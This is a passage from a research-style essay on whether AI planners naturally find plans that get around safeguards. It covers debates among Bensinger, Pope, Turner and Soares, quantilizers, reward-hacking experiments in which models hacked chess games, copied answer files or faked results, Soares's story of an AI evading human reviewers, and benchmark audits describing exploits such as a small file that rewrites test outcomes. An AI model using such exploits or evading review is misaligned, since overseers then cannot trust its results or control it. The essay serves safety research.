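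A commenter in the thread pointed to research finding that gradient descent has much the same biases as setting a network's internal numbers at random, over and over, until the network does well on its training data. If so, training is close to randomly sampling networks. This doesn't directly support Bensinger, though it may seem to, because the plans are not sampled this way but produced by the chosen network. A network drawn at random from all those that predict human text well will mostly write like a person when the situation resembles its training data. Bensinger's worry is about tasks no person has ever done, and the finding doesn't show how the network would plan for those.

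The commenters also disagreed about how much human data can shape an AI's plans. One called language models distillations of human thought, which can pick up people's plans and value judgements along with their facts. Another replied that this argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same data without representing the world as people do. A third proposed asking the AI to predict how a human would do the task, and then following that plan. This would deliberately change the distribution that plans are sampled from and might well make them safer, but presumably only for tasks that a human could do.

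Pope had also pointed out on Twitter that evolution, a search process, produced brains that search for plans, and that the plans those brains make do not look random. In at least this one case, search on top of search did not have the result Bensinger expects. A commenter agreed that this was evidence against the view that superintelligent AI tends to seek power, though perhaps not strong evidence. One case is limited evidence, but brains were the only general-purpose planners anyone had seen before AI.

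Bensinger allows that a planner could be built differently. He writes that developers need "cognitive machinery that somehow samples from a much narrower space of plans", but doubts that they know how to build it. He and Pope agree that the planner's prior over plans matters, but they disagree about the kind of prior that training will produce and how much a better one would help.

### Does success favour lethal plans?

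Even under Bensinger's length-weighted prior, lethal plans may not get most of the weight. Another commenter in the discussion guessed that he was reasoning from robustness. Lethal plans are more robust, on this argument, so more of their minor variations also succeed, and they make up more of the successful plans. On the panel, a robust plan would fix few presses and leave the rest free. But a full plan for taking over the world may be far longer than a plan that simply does the job, and the prior gives a plan less weight for every extra bit.

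Disabling an off-switch shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a plan always works unless the operators switch the AI off, which they would do half the time. Adding steps that disable the switch doubles the plan's chance of success, which makes up for one extra bit of length under the halving rule. If the operators would use the switch 999 times in 1,000, disabling it makes up for about ten bits, which is little more than one character of ordinary program text. If they would always use it, and only then, every successful plan has to disable it, however much text that takes.

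Under this prior, most successful plans would leave the switch alone unless disabling it takes very little text or leaving it alone nearly always makes a plan fail. The second condition may hold for the goals Bensinger has in mind, if any honest attempt at them would alarm the operators. It would not hold for an agent fixing a bug, because operators rarely interrupt that kind of work.

The commenter suspected that Bensinger had tacitly assumed an AI that maximises its chance of success. An AI might instead take the first plan it finds that seems good enough. Whether that plan is dangerous would then depend on the order in which the AI considers plans, which is an empirical question that is hard to answer confidently in advance.

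Another critic accepted that most short successful plans would be disastrous, but thought the reason for this made them a poor guide to practice. The shortest description of a plan for a very hard task may be something like "run this strange program and do what it says", where the program builds a vastly capable AI. The argument would then be nearly circular, because the danger of powerful AI would come from a powerful AI hidden inside the plan. Bensinger replied that the hidden AI only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. That answers the circularity objection, but I would not rely much on the shortest plans to predict what a language model's plans are like. A language model spells out a plan in steps to which it assigns high probability, and the bound of Orseau and colleagues implies that such a planner can find a long plan made of natural steps much more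 easily than a short, peculiar one.

### What a safe plan costs, and whether the planner pays

Alex Turner wrote his doctoral thesis on why agents with different goals might seek power, and proved some of the theorems that Thorstad examines in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In a group discussion, the blogger Zack M. Davis put to him the claim that the tendency to seek power is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that this claim confuses two ideas that involve counting different things.

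*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. *Success-conditioned convergence*, a term Turner coined, is the claim that most plans that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Either claim can hold without the other. A car helps with most errands, but most ways of posting a letter do not involve acquiring one. Conversely, most ways of demolishing a tower block are dangerous, but few goals give anyone a reason to demolish one. Bensinger's random plan is an argument for success-conditioned convergence, although he describes it in terms of instrumental convergence.

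Turner argues that both depend on the AI's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and method of search. A commenter worried that "psychology" makes AI sound human, and Turner agreed that the term was imperfect. Another commenter read it as a prior over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. On that reading, Turner's argument is close to Pope's.

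The world does settle some things. Turner imagines standing in a hallway with bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. With only a few minutes to spare, he cannot eat both, whatever he wants and however he thinks. But the hallway doesn't determine which door he takes. People who say that the danger is in the task, he argues, are implicitly assuming a planner that chooses according to

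$$f(\text{Plans})=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\text{Plans}}\ \text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

which means that it takes whichever plan is likeliest to succeed and cares about nothing else. A planner that did the same but considered only safe plans would succeed less often. Turner calls the difference between their chances of success the *alignment tax*. The world sets the tax, and the planner's psychology decides whether to pay it.

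A small example shows how much the world and the planner's way of choosing each contribute. Suppose an honest plan has an 80% chance of success and a circumvention plan has a 95% chance, a difference of 15 percentage points. In one world, the circumvention plan takes four more bits to write down than the honest plan, and in another it takes four fewer. The table shows how often each of four planners ends up with the circumvention plan.

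| How the planner chooses | Circumvention plan four bits longer | Circumvention plan four bits shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plan likeliest to succeed | 100% | 100% |
| Draws at random, favouring short plans, until one succeeds | 7% | 95% |
| Takes the shortest plan with at least a 75% chance | 0% | 100% |
| Takes the honest plan likeliest to succeed | 0% | 0% |

The length of the circumvention plan has no effect on what the first and last planners do, but it almost entirely determines what the other two do. So Turner is right that we can't predict anything from a fact about plans until we specify a planner. But for some quite ordinary planners, the prediction then depends mostly on facts about the plans.

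At one extreme, no safe plan succeeds, so the tax is as high as it can be. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, where the danger comes from the task itself. The chess games against Stockfish are a similar but harmless case, since every honest plan lost. Even then, a planner can choose not to succeed, and o1-preview attempted no hack in most of its runs. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find and the tax is zero, so any danger comes from the planner's psychology alone. Between these extremes, both the task and the psychology matter. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might refuse a dangerous plan and keep looking until it finds a safe one that works, whereas a malicious AI in the same position probably would not.

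The tax leaves out the effort of searching, which matters a good deal in the zero case. On the original panel, the honest sequence and the circumvention sequence both turn on the green light with certainty, so the difference in their chances of success is zero. But a planner that draws at random needs about 10,000 times as many attempts to find an honest plan as to find a circumvention plan. Turner mentions that safe plans may be hard to find or more complicated, and his zero case requires them to be easy to find, but his definition of the tax measures only how often they succeed. A fuller measure would include the extra searching an honest planner has to do.

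Turner assumes for the sake of argument that his safe planner's constraint is correct, but no real filter is. With an imperfect filter, even a planner designed to be safe may not be, depending on how many circumvention plans there are. Suppose a filter has a 99.9% chance of catching each circumvention plan, independently of the others, and the planner picks the plan most likely to succeed among those that pass. If ten circumvention plans are more likely to succeed than the best honest plan, there is about a 1% chance that any of them gets through. If there are a million such plans, about 1,000 get through, and the planner will certainly choose one.

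That calculation gives some support to a weaker claim that optimising hard for success will by default produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, in large part because of the "high density of unsafe plans". Turner calls this a valid conjecture someone might make, but doesn't endorse it. The claim depends on both how common unsafe plans are and how the planner chooses. It could be wrong because unsafe plans are rarer than its supporters think, or because training for success also teaches a planner to avoid them.

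### When a count is a good explanation

One commenter on Turner's post thought it proved less than Turner supposed. In the commenter's example, someone closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. They will fail, and a good first explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles have that many on the left. In principle, they could succeed by using devices that track every particle and move the door fast enough to let particles cross in only one direction, a possibility known as Maxwell's demon. So the outcome does depend on how the person closes the door, but nobody would give that as the reason an ordinary person fails.

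The commenter suggested that plans might be similar. Perhaps most programs that lead to a mind-uploading device would also kill everyone, and perhaps this is roughly why a real AI that built one would kill everyone, even though a better-aimed AI is possible in principle. The commenter took no strong view on whether this is true, and said only that the possibility of a safer planner does not refute it. Turner still objected to saying that the problem lies in the space of programs rather than in how we generate distributions over them. The commenter conceded that the way we generate programs would be at fault, but thought it might also be fair to blame the space, implicitly assuming a uniform or length-weighted prior.

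The analogy is useful because we understand why the argument works for gas. One reason is that nearly all arrangements of the particles are close to evenly split between the two sides. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% on the left is about 14% with 100 particles, about 1 in 1,400 with 1,000, and less than 1 in 10²³ with 10,000. A real container holds far more particles than that, so any ordinary way of closing the door gives a nearly even split, because none favors uneven arrangements nearly strongly enough to change the result.

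The other reason is that the person at the door doesn't know where the particles are, whereas a planner often has the relevant information. A language model can read a plan that deletes the failing tests and identify it as cheating, and its developers can train it to reject such plans. This already makes it a little like the demon, although it makes mistakes and does not always reject the plans it identifies as cheating.

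On the panel, a planner with a modest knowledge of the honest sequence reversed odds of 10,000 to 1. Reversing odds of 1 in 10²³ would take much more knowledge. Counting plans therefore gives a good first explanation if the resulting odds are far larger than any shift that training is likely to cause. Bensinger has given plausible reasons to think that the odds favour dangerous plans when the goal is extremely ambitious, but has not estimated by how much. Pope and Turner have shown that the odds always depend on an assumption about the planner, but this does not settle whether any planner that developers can build would reverse them.

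### Telling a gas from a planner

For tasks like grading checks, the planner's make-up matters far more than the gas analogy suggests. The fraction of gas on the left doesn't depend on who closes the door, so if planners behave like the gas, models from different developers should get around safeguards at similar rates in the same environment. But in Gray Swan's scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, and in another environment, adding a single line made Fable 5.2 cheat much less.

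Supporters of the analogy can fairly answer that these tasks are easy compared with whole-brain emulation. Human text contains many honest plans for such tasks, and models have had a lot of practice at them. The analogy might hold only for goals so hard that no planner has much idea of what an honest plan looks like. If so, planners should differ less as tasks get harder, and all of them should move towards the dangerous plans. People can test this prediction well before anyone attempts a brain emulation.

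Small formal environments would be a sensible place to start, because the program by Speck and colleagues can calculate the exact share of successful plans that disconnect a sensor. Researchers could train some planners to imitate honest solutions and others only to succeed, then compare how often each disconnects the sensor. If every planner's rate were close to the calculated share, that would favour the explanation that such plans are common because of the world. Large differences between planners would favour Turner's explanation, that it depends on how the planner chooses, particularly if they persisted as the researchers made the honest route longer.

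The history of language models also provides some rougher evidence. In *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a discussion of how models come to misbehave, one contributor recalls that agents built on GPT-4 rarely misbehaved and mostly repeated themselves without making progress. Misbehaviour became much more common with OpenAI's o1 series, which the contributor attributes to greater optimisation power. Turner's weaker conjecture would predict this increase. But o1 was also trained differently, with rewards for reaching correct answers, so its habits may have changed along with its power. And Astra, which is far more capable than o1, rarely games its scenarios.

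A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and change only the amount of search. Researchers could have the model propose *n* plans and carry out the one that scores best, then vary *n*. Suppose 1% of its proposals are circumvention plans and each of them scores higher than any honest proposal. With one proposal the model gets around the safeguard 1% of the time, and with 100 it does so about 63% of the time, although each proposal is still equally likely to be a circumvention plan. If the rate stays near 1% as *n* grows, either circumvention plans do not score better than honest ones or the proposals are less independent than the calculation assumes. Researchers can read the proposals to find out which.

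## Would a planner meet such plans without looking for them?

A planner can think of a circumvention plan and never use it. It *represents* a plan when the plan is among the possibilities it is working with, *evaluates* the plan when it judges how good the plan is, and *adopts* the plan when it carries it out. A cook who thinks of taking out the smoke alarm's battery and decides against it has represented and evaluated the plan but not adopted it. People who call circumvention plans easy to find are often talking about representation, while their critics are often talking about adoption.

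The difference matters when developers give an agent more time to think. Suppose one agent thinks of a circumvention plan in half its runs, prefers it to the honest plan in 40% of those, and carries it out in half of the runs where it prefers it. Another agent thinks of the plan in every run but carries it out in only one in ten. Both use the plan in 10% of their runs. With more time to think, the first agent's rate could double, because it might think of the plan in every run, while the second agent's rate would probably stay the same.

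### A plan built from harmless steps

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) tells the story of an AI that gets around its human reviewers without setting out to. The AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, which has given it an internal filter that shuts down any train of thought resembling the start of deceit.

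The AI has put together an unusually long set of instructions and runs a routine check for flaws by examining a simplified version of the plan, a habit that has recently worked well. It recalls that long instructions once caused glitches on a computer system, so it adds some redundancy. It then repeats the check more thoroughly and finds that the laboratory's delay in starting work grows faster than the length of the instructions. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

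The delays happen because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI doesn't remember any rejections, because its developers kept them out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It can't work out the reason for the delays either, because thinking about the reviewers sets off the filter. But it can still treat a delay as an obstacle to overcome, as it must to be useful as an engineer.

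The AI tries to shorten the instructions, but that would mean dropping too much of the work. It then studies past delays and finds that unfamiliar instructions wait longer, and that delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. At this point the filter cuts off the investigation. Another part of the AI, which deals with stalled work, restarts it, and the filter cuts it off again.

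The AI then translates the problem into an abstract form, a technique that has solved many other problems. The form is a network of points and weighted links, of the kind it uses for strategy games. Some points represent the reviewers, and some weights represent how carefully they check. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so much smaller requests, wait for a particular weekday, and then send the big one.

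The filter has never had to recognise deception in a network, and training it to do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games. In the last part of the story, the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms, finds topics it can't think about normally, and starts repairing what looks like a fault.

The human review is a safeguard, and the AI has found a way past it that takes about fourteen steps. The AI has represented the plan, but not as a plan for evading review. Every thought along the way was about delays, networks or scheduling, so a filter that looks for deceptive thoughts would miss the plan.

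Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AI systems to think like this. He claims that any set of mental tools good enough for hard engineering can be recombined in many ways, and that some of the combinations will get around whatever the developers have blocked. After reading a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the easiest way past the filter would be a translation into networks rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question.

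For instance, an AI might notice that long requests are slow and split them into short ones. If mundane routes like this exist, plans that get around safeguards are even easier to come across than the story suggests. These are also the routes developers are most likely to notice in testing.

The story also depends on the developers making some odd choices. An AI that knew that people review long instructions and that a rejection is no disaster would have no reason to fear a 200-year lockup. The story shows how harmless habits could add up to a plan that gets around safeguards, but not how often they would.

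### Truths and advantages

Soares's argument doesn't depend on the details. Evading the reviewers would get the experiments done sooner, which he calls "a fact about the world rather than the AI". Developers have built a machine that is good at finding and using useful facts, and this is one of them.

He compares advantages of this kind to truths. Suppose developers want an AI never to learn that the Earth is round. This is easy at first, because they can train it on the writings of flat-Earthers. But the AI also learns about shadows, maps and trigonometry, and eventually it can put these together, as Eratosthenes did when he calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows in two Egyptian cities. The developers can't remove trigonometry without crippling the AI. They may not catch it half-believing that the Earth is round, because it can learn the pieces separately and then combine them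 all at once.

Soares thinks an AI will discover the advantages of deception in much the same way. Training it to avoid crude forms of deception may not help, because its aversion may not apply when it describes the situation more abstractly. He points out that people who would refuse to stab 100 civilians may still be willing to drop a nuclear bomb.

Soares's comparison is convincing as an argument that an AI could recognise such plans. An AI that models its surroundings well enough to do difficult work can probably see that a safeguard is in the way. The comparison is weaker as an argument that the AI would adopt them. Anyone who understands the evidence has to accept that the Earth is round, but a bank clerk can understand exactly how to steal from the till and not do it. A plan is only advantageous for a particular objective, and the clerk has objectives besides getting money. Soares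 acknowledges that he asserts this part of the comparison without much defence.

He sees at least two ways out. Developers could build an AI whose objectives deception would not serve. It could think as hard as it liked about deceiving its operators and would correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. He suspects that people who expect honesty to be easy to train are relying on this second approach. In his view it is possible in principle, but requires a far better understanding of the AI's thinking than they suppose.

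### Forbidding one plan at a time

Yudkowsky had described a related difficulty in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If designers penalise the plan an AI rates highest, the AI may switch to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. In his example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, and it considers paying humans to do it. After several more patches it seems to behave well, until it becomes clever enough to think of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

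*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* attributes this to reward. The forbidden behaviour probably scored very well, and the patch leaves most of what made it score well unchanged.

According to Arbital, the difficulty arises only when the AI is searching for whatever meets some criterion, that criterion differs from what the designers really value, and the domain is so rich that nobody can list every plan similar to a forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, designers could forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is almost the centre. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could be this certain about drugs, and notes that businesses often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies.

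Suppose an honest plan scores 80 and 500 variations on a forbidden plan score higher. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose the honest one only after 500 separate patches, or one patch broad enough to cover all the variations. If only three variations score above 80, three patches are enough. The argument therefore assumes that there are many high-value circumvention plans. It includes reasons to expect this in rich domains, but no independent estimate of how many there are.

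In an experiment, Prasad and colleagues had AI agents improve a small language model's score on a programming benchmark. The standard instructions include four specific prohibitions, such as a ban on training with the test data. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the prohibitions and in four of the five runs without them. If agents always switched to the most similar trick that was still allowed, the prohibitions would have made less difference. But there were only nine runs, they differed in length, and the benchmark's creators had also caught agents training on the test data.

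A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry, Paul, agreed with the reasoning but doubted it would matter. He thought a system that maximises something minus a list of ad hoc penalties was so obviously doomed that reasonable people would not build one. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected they would, including agents designed to do only what their overseers approve of.

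### Planners that consider only a few plans

Turner argued in 2022 that agents do not have to work that way. He imagined a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. At first the two versions of him behave alike. But as the son who cares about her judgement gets cleverer, he discovers flaws in it and eventually prefers some absurd plan that she would rate extremely highly. The son who cares about working hard never looks for such flaws, because finding them would not get any work done.

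Searching more plans makes this problem worse, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. Every evaluation contains errors, and a planner that picks the highest-rated plan tends to pick one whose rating is too high. Suppose 1 plan in a million would fool the evaluator into giving it an enormous score. Someone who thinks of five plans has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of coming across one, but an agent that rates every possible plan is certain to choose one. Turner considers this a reason not to build such agents. He notes that they also violate Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, because one part of the system is trying to trick another.

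In Turner's alternative, the agent's values influence which plans it thinks of, because choosing what to think about next is itself a decision. An agent that wants to make diamonds can predict that inventing arguments to fool itself won't produce any, so it looks for better ways to synthesise them instead. Turner sketched a program for such an agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one that looks like an improvement, and repeats.

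Such an agent can still make serious mistakes. A commenter suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner agreed this could happen, but replied that the hard-working boy would be making an error he wants to avoid, whereas the other boy is searching for errors.

Turner's argument covers only plans that fool the agent's own evaluation, and many circumvention plans don't. Soares's AI made no mistake by its own standards when it evaded review, because doing so really would have sped up the work. If being switched off would mean fewer diamonds, an agent that values diamonds has no obvious reason to avoid thinking about its off-switch, unless it also values leaving the off-switch alone. The argument applies more directly to grading checks, since an agent that cares about working software gains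 nothing from a test that passes when the software is broken.

Turner and Soares therefore disagree less about representation than they first seem to. Soares's AI followed a handful of sensible leads rather than rating every possible plan, much as Turner expects realistic agents to. At the last step, however, it ran a brute-force search on an abstract problem to which its aversion to deception no longer applied. Whether a realistic agent would take that step probably depends on whether its values still apply once the problem is restated abstractly, and neither of them offers evidence on that.

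### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a planner called a *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It has a mathematical limit on how often it can choose a harmful plan. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a human would come up with, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, it imitates the human. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a planner that always takes the best-scoring plan a human might produce.

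The limit follows from how the quantilizer changes the probabilities. Let *D(a)* be the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, then scales up what is left so that the probabilities again add up to 1. A plan that survives has its probability multiplied by 1/*q*, and a discarded plan has a probability of zero. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. If *Q(a)* is the new probability, then for every plan

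$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c(a)* be the harm that plan *a* would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If 1 in a million of the human's plans is harmful and *q* is 1%, at most 1 in 10,000 of the quantilizer's choices will be harmful. The share reaches that limit only if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%.

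Only the density of harmful plans under the trusted distribution matters, so nobody has to know which plans are harmful or how many exist in the whole plan space. But the same limit applies to good plans. If a human would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million.

The ten-button panel shows how much depends on the trusted distribution. If that distribution is random button-pressing, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% turns on the green light only about 1% of the time, and when it does, it has nearly always disconnected the sensor. Reducing *q* to 1 in 10,000 makes it succeed every time, but it still almost always disconnects the sensor, and the limit rises to 100%. If the trusted distribution instead comes from the planner that knew a little about the job and pressed the next honest button half the time, a quantilizer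 with *q* at about 0.4% succeeds every time and disconnects the sensor in only 1.4% of cases. At these settings it is equivalent to a planner that keeps drawing plans until one succeeds.

The guarantee also weakens with repetition. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a harmful choice each time will more likely than not make at least one in 10,000 independent choices. If it builds a plan in ten steps and quantilizes each step separately with *q* at 10%, the probability of a particular plan can rise by a factor of ten billion. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

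It also points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a more dangerous AI if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. Human programmers now delegate to AI agents all the time, so delegation would not be bizarre under a distribution based on their current habits.

According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee can fail if plans have large benefits that the score leaves out, because those benefits can offset harm in the human's average. Suppose 1 human plan in 1,000 does 1,000 units of unscored damage and another 1 in 1,000 brings 1,000 units of unscored benefit, so that the two cancel on average. If the damaging plans are in the top 1% by score and the beneficial ones are not, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% loses 100 units per choice on average. If unscored benefits and harms can both be unlimited,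 only imitation has any guarantee.

*When to use quantilization* considers this unlimited case the right one for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have astronomically good or bad effects. Taylor's assumption seems more plausible for limited tasks.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, a pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them by the designer's true standard. But quantilizing did substantially better than imitating the human players on only one task, a hopping robot with *q* at 1%. It did slightly worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

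### Agents that found the way around by themselves

Experiments can show whether agents come across circumvention plans if nobody tells them about the plans in advance. Palisade's chess study is a fairly clean example. Reasoning models often hacked the game even though the prompt did not suggest cheating, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when nudged. But the models played by running commands on a computer, so they could reach the game's files.

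The nudge was that normal play would not work, and it included no hint about how to cheat. The two models that needed it were therefore capable of finding the plan but had lacked a reason to look for one or to prefer it. The reasoning models may have worked out for themselves that they were going to lose.

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on office-like jobs that they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data and searching logs. The instructions asked only for the task to be completed, and Thaman planted no exploits beyond the weaknesses common in such test environments. Exploitation rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models are no longer current, but the design is more informative than chess because honest plans usually worked.

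Two agents came across ways to avoid doing their tasks while looking for ways to do them. In one run, o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log. It listed the contents of the task folder, as any programmer might, noticed a file that already held the answers, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, saw how little it checked, and made up plausible results.

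Thaman also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by rewarding success. V3 exploited its environment 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. The same circumvention plans were available to both, so their later training must account for the difference. That training could have made R1-Zero better at noticing such plans or more willing to use them, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

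In another preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues had five agents run their own research on training a language model. None clearly cheated, even when the researchers tried to provoke them by setting impossible targets or saying that a funding demonstration depended on the results. The researchers credit the clear instructions and the structured procedure, which made agents record every attempt. Another possible reason is that the agents always had more small, legitimate changes to try.

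Other experiments can't answer the question because the researchers supplied the exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied how else a model changes once it learns to reward hack. Before training it on coding tasks, they taught it about particular exploits through synthetic documents or a prompt. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model went on to behave deceptively and attempt sabotage in some tests. Supplying the exploits suited their question, because training by reward can only strengthen something the model tries at least once. They may have done so because the model would rarely have found these exploits alone, or only because waiting for it to find them would have taken a lot of training. The study is evidence about what happens after a model adopts such plans, but it provides little evidence about how easily a model comes across them.

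*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has the same limitation. Its prompts range from a request to reward hack to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Even the neutral prompt describes the exploits, as things language models have done during training.

There are many cases outside such tests. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. It mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and concentrates on surprises that came up during unrelated research. In one case, a system got around human oversight of a task that involved handling physical objects. The collection shows that unsought discoveries happen in many branches of AI, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because people remember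 and report striking cases. Many of these systems also learned by trial and error over many attempts, which is a much broader search than a language model makes in a single task.

### Noticing a plan and going along with it

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives a rough measure of how long models take to find such a plan. Five models each played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to get the solution. Two never used the hidden method. The other three often played several games before first using it, and almost always used it again afterward.

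Finding the trick may have been the main obstacle, with the model using it almost automatically once it had. But the model might have noticed the trick earlier and held back until it lost a game. The model is also more inclined to cheat in some runs than in others, and a run in which it has cheated once is more likely to be one of those. Some of the repetition would therefore occur even if cheating once had no effect on the model.

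Agents that cheat usually show some awareness of what they are doing. Prasad and colleagues examined runs that both of their judges had classed as reward hacking, and six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. The agents differed widely in how they evaluated it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of these runs and questioned whether it was valid in about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 35% but still submitted the result.

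In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, typically by saying that the shortcut was more efficient or that time was limited. This fits Soares's picture quite well, since the agents treated getting around a check as part of solving the problem. They gave no justification for the other 28%, which a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably miss. Written reasoning also isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its decision.

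Low rates of use can also have ordinary explanations. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, at 21%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 47%, close to GPT-5.4's 50%.

A warning against a shortcut also reveals that the shortcut exists. Prasad and colleagues' warning named several kinds, including the two planted in their regression problems. After the warning, GPT-5.4's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. The rise may be chance, but it is what one would expect if a warning makes an agent more likely to think of a shortcut and does little to deter it from taking one.

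Agents can also adopt a shortcut only in part. One of the problems in the same study was pure noise, so no honest method could beat guessing. Agents frequently read the test answers, which the instructions forbade, and used them to compare their candidate solutions. The judges classed only 16% of these runs as reward hacking, because they counted a run only if the final solution depended on the leaked answers. Prasad and colleagues looked for awareness only in runs that did count as reward hacking, so their figures don't show how often an agent saw the shortcut and didn't use it.

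## How many ways around their checks do real systems contain?

Some environments contain no circumvention plans. Suppose an agent plays noughts and crosses through a program that accepts only the number of an empty square. There are 255,168 possible games, so a computer can run through them all and confirm that the program never awards a win to the wrong side. Chess has far too many games for this, but a programmer can still check the code that decides which moves are legal. The models in Palisade's chess experiment could also reach the game's files, so their environment included the computer the game ran on.

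Most counts of ways around checks come from computers that run graded tasks, because there are thousands of these tasks and researchers can attack them one at a time. Open networks are harder to survey because nobody has a list of everything an agent could do on the Internet. People have to infer the total number of flaws from the ones that searchers happen to find.

### Audits of AI benchmarks

In the April 2026 blog post *How we broke top AI agent benchmarks*, Hao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues described an attack on eight leading benchmarks for AI agents. Their program targeted the scoring and solved no tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program scored 100% on five of the benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants,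 and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use desktop software.

The same team then wrote *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the audit in which simple exploits defeated nearly every task in nine of ten benchmarks. The audit used a scanner called BenchJack, which guides a coding agent through three stages. First, the agent works out how the benchmark scores a submission and where the scoring program handles anything that a tested agent could change. Second, it checks those places for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that the tested agent can access. Third, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. BenchJack can read the scoring code, but its exploits may rely only on information and actions available to a tested model.

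BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most of them affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to expose the whole benchmark. The average of about one flaw for every 39 tasks (8,614 tasks in total) therefore understates how exposed the benchmarks are. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, the exploit is a nine-line file. The tests run in the same container the agent has been working in, and the testing tool automatically loads any configuration file with a certain name, so an agent that leaves such a file there can rewrite the result of each test.

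*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an earlier audit, reports implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks it covers. In one of them, τ-bench, an agent could pass the checks on some tasks by doing nothing.

### Terminal Wrench

A single mistake in shared scoring code can affect hundreds of tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects exploits specific to individual tasks, which gives a better idea of how often people write a check that an agent can get around. It starts with 1,860 tasks from five public collections. Each task asks an agent to do a job at a command line, such as configuring a service or training a model, and has its own tests.

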